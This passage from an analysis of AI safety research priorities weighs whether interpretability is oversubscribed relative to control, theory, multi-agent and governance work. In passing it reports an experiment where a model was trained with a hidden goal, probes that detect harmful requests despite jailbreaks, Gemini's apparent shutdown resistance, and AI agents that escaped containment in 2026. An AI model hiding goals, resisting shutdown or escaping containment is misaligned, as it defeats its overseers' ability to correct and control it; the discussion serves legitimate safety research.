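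Amodei also set a nearer goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In December 2026, Anthropic's team still did not consider its monitors reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Amodei also openly told competitors that Anthropic hoped to gain a unique commercial advantage from interpretability. This does not make his argument wrong, but he argues only that interpretability is valuable, without comparing what one more researcher would add there with what they would add elsewhere.

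Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to Segerie, rejected the demand for a clear route to impact. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. This is a fair defence of basic science, but it applies equally to theory. Segerie had also quoted the safety researcher Evan Hubinger on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability. Hubinger replied that he thought the other methods were even harder.

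Nanda defended a more modest role for interpretability in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also from 2025. He argued that neither looking inside models nor testing them from outside is likely to be highly reliable against an AI much smarter than people, so developers should combine several imperfect safeguards. Suppose that reading a model's written reasoning misses 20% of dangerous behaviour, and that an internal check misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, only 6% gets past both. But if the internal check misses everything the first check misses, 20% still gets through.

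Interpretability is worth having if it catches things that other methods miss, even if it isn't the best single method. We can't infer much from this about how many people should work on it, since one small team might be enough to build the internal check. Nanda also wrote that interpretability would probably not be the first choice for the first very powerful systems, because monitoring written reasoning looked like an easier way to make progress.

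### What has happened since the critiques

Some of Segerie's claims are out of date. Segerie wrote in 2023 that interpretability had been mostly useless for learning new facts about the world, citing a study of the chess program AlphaZero that found only concepts people already knew. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a later project in which Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions. Nanda knew of no other example and thought chess was probably an easy case. Segerie also wrote that no interpretability technique was publicly known to be in use in leading models, but Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools.

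An experiment at Anthropic came closer to the problem of deception. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then challenged several teams to discover it. Most succeeded. On one team that could use sparse autoencoders, the member in New York found the goal before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single contest with a goal that researchers had planted, and it doesn't show that the method would find a goal that arose by accident.

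The most practical tool, and one of the simplest, is the probe, a statistical test for whether a model's internal activity contains a particular idea, such as "this request is harmful". When a prompt tricks a model into helping with a harmful request, the model often still represents the request as harmful, and a probe can detect this. Probes need so little computing power that they can run every time someone uses the model. Nanda warned against reading too much into one experiment's 99.9% accuracy, because attackers had not yet had much chance to adapt. Probes predate mechanistic interpretability, so their success is a poor argument for more work on circuits.

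Other cases support Segerie, who predicted in the essay that if DeepMind ever found a model being deceptive, it would probably do so by ordinary prompting. Nanda's team explained Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown in much the same way, although the cause turned out to be confusion rather than deception. In a later review of the essay, Segerie conceded that some of its claims were now incorrect and was more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. Google DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders weakens the first reason.

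Interpretability researchers still disagree about what counts as success. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, acknowledge "mounting concern" that the field's rapid growth has brought too little practical benefit. They propose judging results by whether they lead to concrete decisions outside interpretability. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the opposite complaint, that work survives only if it beats simple methods on some measure, whether or not anyone understands the model better. If that is right, interpretability could have too many people overall but too few trying to understand how models work.

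*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford website, considers the view that researchers should improve models now and seek deeper understanding later. It suggests that people who hold this view should hope somebody else is doing the opposite, which is an argument for some interpretability research. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* defends the field against the charge that it would hardly ever improve safety. The dispute is over how many people should work on interpretability. Nobody in this debate proposes ending the work, and Segerie and Hendrycks both accept that some people should do it.

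### Are other agendas neglected?

An agenda can be small because people overlook it or because they could do little useful work on it. The think tank's survey helps show which explanation fits theory. The ten or eleven people who rated decision theory and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) found both moderately important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. Theorists could fairly object that two years is too short a test. Coefficient Giving evidently saw more promise in theory when it committed $160 million to Resolution in 2026.

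There is a stronger case that multi-agent risk is neglected. This category covers harm from AI systems that interact, for instance by colluding or setting off a chain of errors. Every area in it ranked in the top 30, though no more than seven people rated any of them. These high ratings look well judged after the incidents of summer 2026, when groups of AI agents escaped containment. It is hard to say how neglected the problem still is, because it is unclear how many people work on it.

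O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance out of their survey. Segerie considered governance neglected because most safety funding went to alignment. But in the September 2025 headcount, almost as many people worked in governance and other non-technical areas as in technical research. Governance is not tiny by the field's standards, though it may still need more people because its problems could occupy thousands.

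Which agenda a donor should support can depend on how much money is available, as security research shows. Respondents rated controlling access to AI models 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. The survey concluded that such problems needed larger programmes over two to five years. This resembles Kitcher's S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first. A donor with $200 million should therefore support some agendas that a donor with $10 million might reasonably avoid.

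The other common explanation for small agendas is a lack of supervisors, a limit that Nanda also described to 80,000 Hours. Suppose control has one available mentor, with room for three students. A fourth student would add almost nothing there and might achieve more in interpretability, even if control is the more important agenda. A senior researcher who moved to control to mentor would create room for three more students. The field could therefore have the right split of students between agendas, given the mentors available, but far too few senior researchers in control.

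Ngo believed that so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw no equally promising alternative, and he wanted advocates of other agendas to explain theirs better. If the problem is a shortage of good problems to work on, more publicity would not help an agenda whose supporters can't yet say what a newcomer should do.

### How much the experts' opinions are worth

Respondents to the think tank's survey rated areas they knew, and many probably worked on them. All but one rated at least one area as both important and tractable, as one would expect from people judging their own choice of career. The survey was anonymous, so the think tank couldn't check for this bias. The bias may also differ between agendas. If interpretability researchers are unusually self-critical and multi-agent researchers unusually enthusiastic, the ranking will partly reflect that difference in temperament.

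The experts also influence each other. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus include Hendrycks, Barez (who co-wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*), staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the donor Jaan Tallinn. Agreement between an expert report, an article and a funder's priorities can be weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people may have shaped all three. Experts also read the same press, so any survey taken after January 2026 could reflect the breakthrough label as well as their own judgement.

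Ngo, who defended interpretability, conceded that people were "probably overweighting it". Opinions that go against a person's interests deserve more weight, but this one adds little to Segerie's figures for junior researchers' projects because it relied on them. Those figures include the ARENA count, which the course's organiser disputed.

Nanda's view is more informative, because few people have recruited or trained more interpretability researchers. In July 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours to expect interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed", because its puzzles are attractive and its teaching materials are good. 80,000 Hours summarised Nanda's view as being that interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research. Nanda advised newcomers with no strong preference to choose a more neglected agenda, and was glad that Cody Rushing, a former MATS fellow,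 had moved to control research at Redwood.

This advice is the closest any of these experts comes to saying that moving one person would raise expected progress. It applies only to people who would do equally well in either field. Nanda thought the best interpretability researchers might be much less effective elsewhere, and he still wanted more talented people in every safety agenda, including interpretability.
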